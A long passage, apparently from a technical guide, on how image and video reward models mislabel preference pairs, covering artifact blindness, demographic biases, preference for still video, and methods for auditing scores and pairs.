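If the prompt asks for three cups on a crowded market stall, an object detector can check for the cups but doesn't reward the crowd. It also detects large, separate objects on a plain background more easily than small ones in a busy scene. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with Grounding DINO as the reward, it produced simpler scenes with the objects in the centre, and its images became less varied and realistic. Training with ORM had the same effect, so the problem isn't limited to detectors. Both rewards check whether the named things are present and give the model little reason to draw anything else.

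The larger model benefited only slightly. The WISE benchmark uses GPT-4o to score images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Training the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on Grounding DINO raised its consistency score from 0.434 to 0.445 but lowered its realism score from 0.547 to 0.517.

Detector scores also tie so often that it makes more sense to use the detector to reject candidates with the wrong objects, then rank the rest by another score.

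### Malformed structure

With every reward they used, Hong and colleagues saw malformed objects in the trained generator's images, including impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scores penalise such errors, they collected 202 pairs of images, each pair sharing a prompt. People had judged one image in each pair free of artifacts and the other to contain them. The fifth column counts a tie as half right, as the researchers did, and the last leaves ties out.

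| | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% | 78% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% | 74% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% | 42% |
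| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% | 40% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% | 81% |

The test involved no training, so it bears directly on labelling. With 202 pairs, random guessing would score within about seven percentage points of 50% about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA therefore did no better than guessing. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, another predictor of image quality, scored the malformed image higher more often than guessing would explain. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the malformed one 0.290.

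UnifiedReward does better when ties are excluded. It gave the two images different scores in only 110 of the 202 pairs, but it was right on 78% of those, almost as often as ArtifactReward. Its main problem is that its scores are too coarse, which a developer can partly fix by generating more candidates or by using the probabilities behind its written scores. Generating more candidates won't fix HPS, which gave different scores in every pair but was wrong on nearly half of them.

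ArtifactReward is the researchers' own remedy. They took about 200 images, some clean and some malformed, and asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B a plain question about whether each contained unrealistic artifacts. A program then collected the images that the model had got wrong, had a language model suggest why, rewrote the question accordingly and kept the best versions. After several rounds, the question named particular faults, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and told the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

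$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The images used to improve the question and the images used in the test seem to come from the same small collection, so the figure may be lower than 80% for images from other generators.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each reward in their training experiment. The table gives WISE scores for the generators trained on HPS.

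| | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, before training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

HPS alone improved the smaller model on all three measures, including realism, which simple reward hacking doesn't explain. On the larger model, it improved aesthetics but worsened consistency and realism. A flawed score can apparently still improve a weak generator, though a better one has more quality to lose.

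Adding ArtifactReward raised realism sharply at both model sizes but lowered aesthetics by about seven points. The researchers consider this drop acceptable because it came partly from removing exaggerated colour. Aesthetics fell mainly when HPS was part of the reward. When they added ArtifactReward to Grounding DINO on the smaller model, aesthetics rose from 0.440 to 0.507. The realism gains deserve some caution because GPT-4o's realism score and ArtifactReward both come from asking a vision-language model whether a picture looks real. Even without those gains, the 202-pair test is a good reason for dataset builders to check the positives with a separate artifact score, whatever main reward model they use.

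Rich Preference Optimization, by Zhao and colleagues, repairs images instead of only ranking them. One vision-language model critiques an existing image, a second turns the critique into editing instructions, and an editing model applies them while keeping most of the picture unchanged. The original and edited images form a pair that differs mainly in what the critique mentioned. This method also avoids sampling extra candidates from the generator.

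The editing often fails, so the pipeline still needs a reward model to pick the better version. ImageReward scored the edited image higher about 60% of the time. In the other cases, the pipeline kept the pair and labeled the original as the preferred image. If an edit corrects a hand but ImageReward doesn't score the edited image higher, the label will be backwards.

Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100,000 human-labelled pairs, then on 100,000 edited pairs. The second step raised its ImageReward score from 0.278 to 0.440, compared with 0.364 for a model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. However, they had used ImageReward to label the edited pairs, so this comparison favours them. On PickScore the two models were practically equal, at 20.75 and 20.74. With SDXL, the edited pairs raised ImageReward from 0.918 to 0.935 and slightly lowered PickScore. The method seems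 to be about as good as more human labels for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but these results come from reward models, which may miss the faults that the critiques were meant to fix.

### Whose faces score highest

A reward model's score can also depend on who is in the picture. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one such bias to human judgements. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces by either image quality or aesthetic preference, and then to rate how attractive each face was. They told participants that AI had generated all the faces, though half were real photographs.

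The researchers then compared only the real photographs, which should be equally realistic. People tended to rank the more attractive face higher even when the instructions asked about image quality (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. Participants may also have rated a face as more attractive because they had already ranked its picture highly, which could explain part of the link.

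To test whether reward models share this bias, the researchers took 100 photographs and used an editing model to vary 40 facial attributes one at a time, producing 16,000 images. They used the reward models to score every image against the caption "a photo of a face" and measured how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit.

| | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among 40 attributes |
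|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

HPSv2.1 also gave lower scores to faces edited to look chubby (−0.58), and PickScore gave higher scores to younger ones (0.56). "Attractive" wasn't among the five strongest attributes for CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor, neither of which learned from human preferences between generated images. ImageReward showed a weaker bias, which may be because its annotators' instructions stressed prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness. Ordinary candidates also vary in composition and lighting, so attractiveness would explain less of their scores than these correlations suggest. Even so, Mannering and colleagues found that generators aligned with such preferences produced younger and more feminine faces and could override prompts that asked for unattractive ones.

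Race and gender affect scores too. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared images that differed only in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, and CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last. VQAScore scored images of White people higher than images of Black people for positive prompts and lower for negative ones. For prompts naming an occupation, scores followed the share of US workers in that job who are women.

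They also optimised these scores by adjusting only the starting noise of three image generators, keeping the generators themselves fixed. With PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of images that initially showed a Black person ended up showing someone a classifier labelled White, although the prompts didn't mention race. Adjusting the noise optimises the score far more aggressively than choosing among 16 candidates does, so these figures are closer to a worst case. The direct comparisons matter more for labelling. If a generator draws doctors of several races for the prompt "a doctor at a hospital", labelling with HPS will tend to make the White doctor the positive example, and DPO will then make the others rarer.

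The direction of the bias varies between models and between studies. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) measured gender preference on a scale where positive values favour men and negative values favour women. CLIP scored −0.07, PickScore −0.12 and HPSv2.1 −0.10, but HPSv2.0 scored +0.60. All three preference models started from CLIP, so HPSv2.0's strong preference for men came from its training on human choices. On ethnicity, the study found that HPSv2.0 leaned slightly towards Middle Eastern people, HPSv2.1 towards Latino people and PickScore towards East Asian people, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS favoured White people. Even two versions of one reward model can lean in opposite directions, so a developer has to test the exact version used for labelling, on prompts like those in the dataset.

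## What video reward models get wrong

Video reward models can make every mistake image reward models make, and they also have to judge how a picture changes over time. Their best-documented mistake in judging these changes is to prefer clips with little motion. Training a generator on preference pairs built from such scores may therefore lead it to produce nearly still videos.

### Why a clip is harder to score than a picture

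Most reward models sample only some of the frames. VideoReward takes two per second, so a glitch that lasts a fifth of a second has a 60% chance of falling between sampled frames. Many models also return a single score for the whole clip, which can't show that only the last second of a five-second clip was bad.

In their survey of post-training for video, Li and colleagues add that reliable labels for motion and continuity are scarce and expensive, so developers fall back on proxies. Many of these proxies measure how similar neighbouring frames are. If $f_t$ stands for the list of features that an image model extracts from frame $t$, a typical measure for a clip of $T$ frames is

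$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos(f_t, f_{t+1})$$

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Flicker and melting objects lower $C$, which is why developers use it. But movement lowers it too, and a clip that repeats one frame from start to finish gets the maximum score of 1.

Averaging an image reward model's scores over a video's frames can also favor frozen clips. A clip that holds one attractive frame gets that frame's score, so it can score higher than a clip that moves through both attractive and plainer frames.

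### The motion ladder

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly reward-model scores favour stillness. In video editing, the user supplies a clip and an instruction. If the instruction is to change a walking man's coat, he should keep walking in the edited clip.

The researchers took 120 edited clips from VE-Bench, a benchmark with human ratings, made by eight editing models. From each they built a "motion ladder" of four clips of equal length:

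- the original edit
- hold-2, which keeps every second frame and shows it twice
- hold-4, which keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times
- a frozen clip, which repeats the first frame throughout

They then counted how often one of the three altered clips got the highest score. Picking at random from the four clips would give 75%. They tested VideoReward, VideoScore and a composite of the kind developers assemble themselves. The composite adds up how well the edit follows the instruction, how well it preserves the source and how consistent neighbouring frames are. The last column of the table shows how closely each score followed people's ratings of the original edits.

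| | Altered clip scored highest | Original beat hold-2 | Original beat frozen clip | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 97% | 6% | 1% | 0.55 |
| VideoReward, motion quality | 98% | 11% | 7% | 0.09 |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% | 43% | 0.46 |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% | 50% | 0.18 |

The composite and VideoReward's motion score both give higher scores to clips with less motion. The two overall scores mostly fail to detect the damage: they ranked an altered clip first 76% and 80% of the time, close to random choice. Much of the composite's bias comes from its consistency term. Without that term, the composite ranked an altered clip first 62% of the time, slightly less often than chance.

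The composite score tracks human ratings of ordinary edits about as well as any score in the table, but it ranks a frozen clip above the original 99% of the time. Testing only on ordinary outputs would not have revealed this.

Li and colleagues collected 500 votes from 25 raters on clips from 30 source videos. Raters chose the original over hold-2 in 96% of votes and over hold-4 in 98%. VideoReward's motion score matched the majority preference in only 20% of the hold-2 comparisons.

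Hold-2, though, shows the same action in the same time while updating the picture half as often, so raters may have disliked the stutter more than the loss of motion. Generators that lose motion tend to produce slow, smooth clips. The closest test to this slowed each edit to a fifth of its speed and blended neighbouring frames to fill the gaps. The composite still scored the slowed clip higher about two thirds of the time, and VideoReward's motion score was higher for it 89% of the time, but the human study didn't include this version.

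The result for VideoReward also seems inconsistent with the IsoVRBench tests, where it averaged 73.9% on pairs that included shuffled frames and stuttering motion. One possible reason is that the VE-Bench edits come from early editing models, whose clips often flicker. Repeating frames removes some of that flicker, so a score that penalises flicker would go up.

A strong general-purpose model did only partly better. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to rate another set of edits from 1 to 7. It gave the frozen clips an average of 3.71, compared with 5.29 for the originals, but it rated hold-2 (5.38) and hold-4 (5.29) no lower than the originals.

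### What happens to motion under optimisation

The same researchers then optimised video editors against these scores by training a small LoRA correction with a reward-gradient method, applied only to the last denoising step. The table gives the change in motion, measured by optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames.

| Score used in training | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
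|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical-flow consistency | −35% | −88% |
| Their repaired reward model | +1% | +9% |

Trained with the composite, UniVideo lost 61% of its motion while its CLIP score for prompt match rose, so a developer who tracked only prompt match would have seen an improvement. The same composite increased motion on CogVideoX-2b, so a score's bias on the ladder doesn't determine how training will change a particular generator.

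These percentages come from very few clips. The CogVideoX-2b column covers eight clips, and the UniVideo column covers only edits that had real motion to begin with. The UniVideo subset probably has six clips, because the repaired model kept more motion than the composite on every one, and the published p-value of 0.016 is what a sign test gives for six out of six. Across all the UniVideo edits, the loss was 28%.

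Adjusting only the starting noise can also exploit the bias, without fine-tuning. When the researchers did this with UniVideo, motion fell by 55%.

Best-of-N selection, which sampled edits from UniVideo with varied settings and kept the highest-scoring one, caused no clear loss of motion. The candidates were all natural outputs, so none was a frozen copy of a good clip.

This is mildly reassuring for anyone building preference pairs, since they also select from natural outputs. But the experiment didn't train a generator on the chosen clips. If stillness had a correlation of only 0.1 with the score, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates would be 0.18 standard deviations stiller than average, by the same arithmetic as for saturated colour. A small test would miss that difference. Yet the positive would be the stiller clip in about 60% of pairs, and DPO could easily learn that pattern from a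 large dataset.

Experiments that trained on selected pairs had mixed effects on motion. In Liu and colleagues' VideoDPO experiments, motion fell in VideoCrafter2 but rose in T2V-Turbo (from 27.8 to 29.9) and CogVideo (from 31.3 to 38.9). The motion term in the score may have protected motion in the latter two models. Training on VisionReward's pairs reduced motion in CogVideoX whichever selection rule its developers used.

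### A reward model that takes motion as an input

Li and colleagues traced the problem to the information captured by their reward model's internal features. They trained a simple classifier on those features to tell original edits from altered ones. The classifier recognised frozen clips 96.2% of the time but hold-2 clips only 52.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Further training on ladder pairs left the reward model's accuracy on hold-2 at 47%.

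They therefore gave the model the differences between neighbouring frames as a second input:

$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1} - x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is frame $t$, and the tanh function keeps very large changes from dominating. All differences are zero in a frozen clip, and alternate differences are zero in hold-2.

A model with this input could learn that more change is always better. To prevent that, the researchers trained it on negative examples from the ladder and on others with fabricated motion, made by randomly shifting each frame of the original by up to six pixels and rotating it by up to two degrees, so that the picture jittered. They also added an anchor loss term that keeps the new model's scores correlated with the old model's on ordinary edits. Removing each part in turn shows its effect.

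| | Original beat hold-2 | Original beat fabricated motion | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without fabricated-motion negatives | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The full model never scored an altered clip highest on the VE-Bench ladders, and it agreed with the majority of raters in 87% of the comparisons involving altered clips. A simpler repair, adding a separate term for matching the source clip's motion, only reduced the share of ladders on which an altered clip scored highest from 51% to 31%. Optimising the starting noise to raise that version's score increased motion by 52%, so the repair had replaced the original bias with one towards more motion.

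The researchers ran all these tests themselves, mostly on alterations like those in the training data. Repeated frames are also easy to detect by a shortcut, because the difference between them is exactly zero, which doesn't happen in natural slow motion. The slowed and blended clips have no exact repeats, and the model still preferred the original in 95% of cases, which is better evidence that it learned something general. No one has yet published a test of the model for choosing preference pairs. It may also be harder to apply to text-to-video generation, where there is no source clip to show how much should move.

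### Still clips from an image score

The same failure appeared in a full-scale training run of LongCat-Video, a generator from the Chinese company Meituan. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes how online reinforcement learning pushed the generator towards static video when the only reward was the average score across frames from HPSv3, an image reward model. The report shows example clips but does not measure how much motion disappeared.

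They fixed the drift towards stillness by adding separate rewards for motion and text alignment, using VideoReward-type models fine-tuned on their own labels. The motion model gave higher scores to videos with certain colours, so they trained and ran it on greyscale video, a simple precaution for any score meant to measure only movement. According to the report, the motion reward counteracted the drift while HPSv3 continued to improve the look of the frames.

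Too much weight on motion causes the opposite problem. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) observed that a generator optimized heavily or early for a motion score may produce rapid flicker or a shaking camera, which raise the score without any real action. They also found that raising motion could lower text alignment, and vice versa. When they trained the small video generator Wan2.1 on a fixed sum of VideoReward's scores, its VBench total stayed almost level (79.58 before, 79.46 after), but image quality fell from 67.65 to 66.61 and the score for placing objects fell from 68.08 to 62.89. Their remedy adjusts the weights during training, giving less to any score that no longer distinguishes the candidates. With the same scores, it brought the total to 79.84 and kept most of the placement score.

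### Why preference pairs favour still clips

Reward models may have learned this bias from people. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag et al., 2025) points out that current generators make clean clips when little moves but flawed ones when there is a lot of motion. Annotators therefore tend to choose a clip of a dancer barely swaying over one of a full spin with a distorted arm. This doesn't contradict the ladder votes, because people prefer motion when the clips are otherwise the same, and two clips made from different noise usually differ in other ways too.

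The researchers tested this on their own generator. They made two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts and had people choose between them. Removing ties left about 10,000 pairs. DPO on these pairs improved almost everything except motion. On a set of prompts about human action, VBench's measure of motion fell from 83.7 to 72.6. A reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would have produced the same labels and presumably the same drop in motion.

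Their first remedy was to make both clips in a pair move alike. They took a real video $x$, mixed it with two different samples of noise, and had the generator denoise each mixture:

$$x_n = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon$$

With $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, the generated videos keep the real video's layout and movement but differ in their details. People then labelled these matched pairs.

In the second remedy, DenseDPO itself, people label each second of a matched pair separately, and the loss favours the clip they preferred in that second. The table gives VisionReward scores on 128 prompts with difficult motion.

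| Training pairs | Amount of motion | Text alignment | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.192 |
| Unmatched, human labels | 0.535 | 0.867 | 0.371 |
| Matched, human labels | 0.652 | 0.843 | 0.341 |
| Matched, human labels for each second | 0.680 | 0.863 | 0.376 |
| Matched, VisionReward labels | 0.622 | 0.785 | 0.347 |
| Matched, GPT o3 labels for each second | 0.672 | 0.842 | 0.368 |

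Matching recovered most of the lost motion but slightly reduced text alignment and visual quality, and labelling each second recovered the rest of the motion. But when VisionReward labelled the matched pairs, motion still fell from 0.680 to 0.622. Matching therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the difference in motion that a biased scorer can act on. The last two rows also used pairs made from all 55,000 of the group's real videos, so they had more data than the human labels provided.

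The method needs a suitable real video for every prompt, which is the main obstacle for a developer with an existing sampling pipeline. The pairs also no longer reflect what the generator does when it starts from pure noise, including how much motion it produces on its own.

### Distorted clips as negatives

Skywork AI wanted to improve motion in its open video generator, *SkyReels-V2* (2025), without harming anything else, so it looked for pairs of clips with similar text alignment and visual quality but different motion. Annotators reviewed clips generated from the same prompt and discarded pairs that differed in other ways or had an unclear subject. Almost 80% of the pairs failed this check, so human labelling alone would have been very expensive.

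They got more pairs by damaging real videos. The real clip was the positive, and they made the negative in one of several ways:

- adding noise to the clip and denoising it again, which slightly corrupts faces and other details
- regenerating the clip from its first frame, which can deform bodies
- regenerating it from its caption alone, which causes the largest errors
- changing the frame rate, so that things move too much, too little or erratically
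- corrupting small regions of the picture
- playing scenes such as a moving car or a flying bird backwards

The developers used the combined set of 30,000 pairs to train a reward model for motion, not to train the generator directly. They then generated eight clips per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the generator on those pairs with DPO. They did this in three stages of 20,000 pairs each, sampling new clips from the improved generator each time.

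This is best-and-worst-of-N selection with a purpose-built scorer, and its weakness is that the scorer may have learned shortcuts instead of how to judge motion. In the automatic pairs, the positive is real video and many of the negatives are generated, so a model can separate them by the fine texture that generators leave behind. When it later scores eight generated clips, it may rank highest the one with the most camera-like texture. A scorer could also pick out the reversed clips by learning that cars never drive backwards. The human-labelled pairs should weaken the texture shortcut, because they compare generated clips with each other. The matching also applied only to the reward model's training data. The best and worst of eight can still differ in looks or prompt match, and the scorer, which isn't given the prompt, can't prevent that.

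*SkyReels-V2* went through three other stages of post-training, so the finished model's results don't show how much these pairs contributed.

*Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) takes a more direct approach, skipping the reward model and training the generator with real clips as the preferred examples and edited versions of them as the negatives. This removes the need to sample videos from the generator. However, the generator may learn to avoid distortions it never produced, while its own typical faults may never appear among the negatives.

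### Real videos as positives

The best of N candidates may still be bad. In *RealDPO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that when they prompted the generator CogVideoX-5B for a complex human action, all the clips it made from that prompt had badly coordinated limbs, so none was good enough to be the positive example. They instead used real clips of everyday activities from the stock-video site Pexels, which they filtered with a vision-language model and by hand, then captioned with another model. For each caption, the generator made three clips from different noise to serve as negatives. This method uses no reward model, so reward-model biases can't enter the labels.

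The researchers compared the result with fine-tuning on the same real videos and with two methods that use reward models. LiFT gives clips with higher scores more weight in training, and the other method applies DPO to pairs labelled by VideoReward.

| | Users, overall quality | Users, motion quality | VBench, amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 65.6% | 65.6% | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuned on real videos | 58.2% | 59.1% | 66.7 |
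| LiFT | 67.3% | 65.0% | 38.9 |
| DPO, VideoReward labels | 61.0% | 57.2% | 50.0 |
| RealDPO | 73.3% | 71.0% | 55.6 |

Users ranked RealDPO's clips highest. RealDPO also kept the original amount of motion, while both reward-model methods reduced it. Fine-tuning on the same videos added motion, but users liked the resulting clips less, which again suggests that the negatives matter.

Only the order of the user figures is easy to interpret. The researchers call them win rates, but they average about 64% or 65% in each column, whereas ordinary win rates among five methods would average 50%. The motion figures are all multiples of one eighteenth, so the test set may be small enough for a single clip to change the result by more than five points. Qwen2-VL, used as an automatic judge, gave nearly equal scores for motion quality, with 91.7% for RealDPO and 92.0% for DPO with VideoReward's labels.

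Using real videos as the positives can also teach the generator a shortcut. DPO trains it towards whatever distinguishes the positives from the negatives, which here includes not only better limbs but also other features of stock footage, such as its grain, lighting, framing and choice of people. Some of these may be easier to learn than better limbs. Training on such pairs might also move the generator away from cartoons or unusual camera styles that a developer wants.

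### Physical errors and brief faults

There is much less evidence on whether reward models detect impossible physics. Some can't detect that a clip is playing backwards. Reversing a clip leaves every frame intact, so the average of the frame scores stays the same. The consistency measure $C$ also stays the same, because the similarity of two frames is the same in either order. Such scores rate a ball that rises from the floor into someone's hand as highly as one that falls. A model that processes the frames in order could in principle detect the difference, and *SkyReels-V2* uses reversed clips to try to train this ability.

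Brief faults are better documented. Wu and colleagues had people label matched pairs of clips second by second, and in more than 60% of the pairs, each clip was better than the other for at least one second. A single label for the whole clip is wrong about part of such a pair, and DPO then trains the generator towards the preferred clip's faulty seconds as well as its good ones.

Reward models were also less accurate on whole clips than on short segments. VisionReward agreed with people on 72.5% of one-second segments but only 62.1% of five-second clips, and VideoReward fell from 71.9% to 59.7%. GPT o3 fell from 70.0% to 53.5%, but its accuracy on the full clips rose to 70.6% when it judged each second separately and the majority verdict was used. The segment and clip labels came from different sets of pairs, so these drops are approximate. The gain from voting is more reliable because GPT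 o3 was tested on the same clips with and without it. However, the gain depends on the two clips showing the same action at the same moment, which is true of matched pairs but not of candidates generated from separate noise.

Many pipelines combine scores in a way that hides short faults. *KVPO* (2026), a method for training long-video generators, scores each segment and averages the results, so one ruined segment in a ten-segment clip lowers the clip's score by only a tenth of that segment's drop. One of LongCat-Video's two HPSv3 rewards uses only the highest-scoring 30% of frames, because scenes that change over time make some frames match the caption poorly. A fault confined to the other 70% doesn't affect that reward. A developer who stores the segment scores can check the lowest one before accepting a clip as a positive, although noise can make the lowest score misleadingly low, so this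 check will sometimes reject a good clip.

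## Checking the reward model, the pairs and the trained generator

The errors described so far leave traces that developers can look for. Looking takes the fewest resources before the reward model has labelled anything, and the most after training. No single check finds every error, so developers need to run several in order.

### Changing one property at a time

A perturbation test changes one property of an output and records how the score moves. For an image $x_i$ and a change of size $d$, the result is

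$$\Delta_i(d) = r(c, x_i^{(d)}) - r(c, x_i)$$

The developer averages this over a hundred or more images, testing several sizes of change in both directions. If the average peaks at the unaltered image, the scorer penalises edits in general. If it keeps rising in one direction, best-and-worst-of-N selection will favour that direction.

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, used this design to test whether scorers respond to skin tone. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces without changing the other pixels. Both edits lowered Aesthetic Score and PickScore. Applying the same shift to everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the scorers were reacting to the editing and not to skin tone. Every perturbation test needs a placebo edit of this kind. Xu also found that strongly blurring the photographs raised their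 PickScore, which fits the blurred outlines that Wu and colleagues saw after training on PickScore.

Small changes in raw score can affect which images a reward model selects. HPSv2's scores moved by only a few thousandths, and Xu calls the model practically insensitive to the change. But choosing the best of four generated faces by HPSv2 made the skin 14 degrees darker, on a standard scale of skin lightness, than choosing at random. HPSv2's scores span a narrow range, so a few thousandths may be enough to change which image scores highest. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of scores among one prompt's candidates makes the results comparable between scorers.

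Results also depend on the test images. With Aesthetic Score, the same selection made the selected faces 26 degrees darker for SDXL's images but almost no different for real photographs. Xu concludes that tests on generated images alone are misleading. But a dataset builder is choosing among generated images, so the test should use outputs from the generator that will supply them.

### Tests for colour, prompt match, anatomy and motion

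The developer can score copies of an image with its saturation multiplied by 0.7, 0.85, 1.15 and 1.3, then do the same for contrast. The test should include some prompts for muted colours, because a score that rises with saturation is plainly wrong for those prompts.

To test whether a reward model detects a mismatch between prompt and image, *CROC* (2025) compares its score for a matching pair with its score for a pair in which one detail is wrong, such as a blue sheep for the prompt "a white sheep". The mismatch can be made by changing the image or the prompt. Changing the image is closer to labelling, where all candidates share a prompt. The test should run in both directions, so that the white sheep has to score higher for "a white sheep" and the blue sheep for "a blue sheep". A reward model that ignores the prompt gives the same image the higher score both times, so it passes one direction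 and fails the other. If a pass requires both, that model never passes, while random guessing passes 25% of the time.

Anatomy is harder to test because editing a body leaves marks in the image. When Xu stretched and narrowed bodies in generated images, the scores tended to fall as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) but had almost no relation to body width. A developer who redraws a hand with six fingers should therefore also redraw the same hand with five, as a control. Naturally occurring pairs, like the 202 that Hong and colleagues used, avoid this problem, but people have to find them.

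To test the motion score, the developer can repeat frames as in the motion ladder, slow clips down and blend their frames, and add artificial shake. Each part of a score needs its own test. For example, VideoReward's motion score failed on the ladder, but Li and colleagues found that its text-alignment score ranked an altered clip first only 22% of the time.

### Reading ties

It's best to count correct orders, reversed orders and ties separately. Suppose one scorer gets 60 of 100 pairs right and ties on 40, while another gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Giving half credit for ties puts both at 80%. The first is much safer, because the developer can drop the ties or break them with another score, while the second would put 20 wrong labels into the dataset.

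Very small score differences should also count as ties. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that slightly changing an image changed its scores on all three metrics tested. VQAScore changed least on average, but some of its scores still changed dramatically. A developer can crop images by a pixel or two, record how much the scores change, and treat any difference below the 95th percentile of those changes as a tie.

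To report accuracy with ties included, Liu and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest accuracy. Choosing the threshold on the test pairs slightly inflates a scorer's measured accuracy, so a developer should set it on separate pairs.

Perturbation tests can only find faults that someone thought to test for. They also don't show how often a fault affects ordinary candidates, which is a reason to look at the pairs themselves.

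### Having people judge a sample of pairs

After building the pairs, the developer draws a random sample of them and asks people which output in each pair they prefer. They don't see the scores or labels, and the output labeled positive appears on the left or right at random.

Suppose the judges agree with the label on 170 of 200 pairs, or 85%. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, shows how precise that figure is:

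$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.85$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 89%. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many pairs.

The overall figure can hide large differences between small-margin and large-margin pairs. In this invented breakdown, the developer sorted the dataset by margin and drew 50 pairs from each quarter.

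| Margin | Agreements out of 50 | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 33 | 66% | 52–78% |
| Second quarter | 42 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Third quarter | 46 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Largest quarter | 49 | 98% | 90–100% |

The margin is informative here, so giving less weight to pairs with small margins makes sense. If agreement were the same in all four groups, filtering by margin would not help. If agreement fell in the group with the largest margins, the reward model might be giving extreme scores to some rare defect.

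Even a perfect reward model wouldn't agree with human raters 100% of the time, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. Repeating some items without telling raters measures how consistent each person is. In *ScoreDial* (2026), which tests fine control of image attributes, each of 15 raters saw 48 images in random order, including eight repeats. Having two people judge each pair measures disagreement between people, and a third person can settle any differences.

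Asking annotators for a general preference can also miss particular faults. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) had annotators paint over the parts of an image that looked wrong, then calculated the share of the image they had painted. The annotators were more consistent with this method than with ratings from 1 to 5.

An audit of 200 pairs has a 13% chance of containing no example of a defect that affects 1% of pairs. It also can't detect a bias that the judges share with the reward model. Mannering and colleagues found that people's preference for attractive faces also distorts the leaderboards built on their votes. Judges with that preference would approve labels biased by it.

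### What else separates the positives from the negatives

The next check asks what the generator could learn from the pairs besides quality. For any measurable trait $t$, the standardised difference is

$$d_t = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_i\big[t(x_i^w) - t(x_i^l)\big]}{s_t}$$

where $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the trait among candidates for the same prompt. If the positives have an average saturation of 0.46, the negatives 0.40, and $s_t$ is 0.08, the difference is 0.75 standard deviations. With 16 candidates per prompt and normal distributions, this implies a correlation of about 0.21 between saturation and the score. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the developer should look at their size.

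Good measures of these traits already exist. *ATune* (2026), a method for retouching photographs, measures brightness by median log intensity and contrast by the interquartile range of lightness. It also measures haze and the loss of detail in shadows and highlights. It includes only measures that tracked known amounts of the distortion they were meant to measure, ignored other distortions and added information that the other measures lacked. For video, average optical flow measures motion. An object detector can count objects and find people not mentioned in the prompt.

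Diversity is a property of a set of images, so it needs a different calculation. For a group of similar prompts, the developer can compute the average distance between the image features of the positives, then do the same for the negatives. If the positives are much closer together than the negatives, the dataset may teach the generator to make images that look alike.

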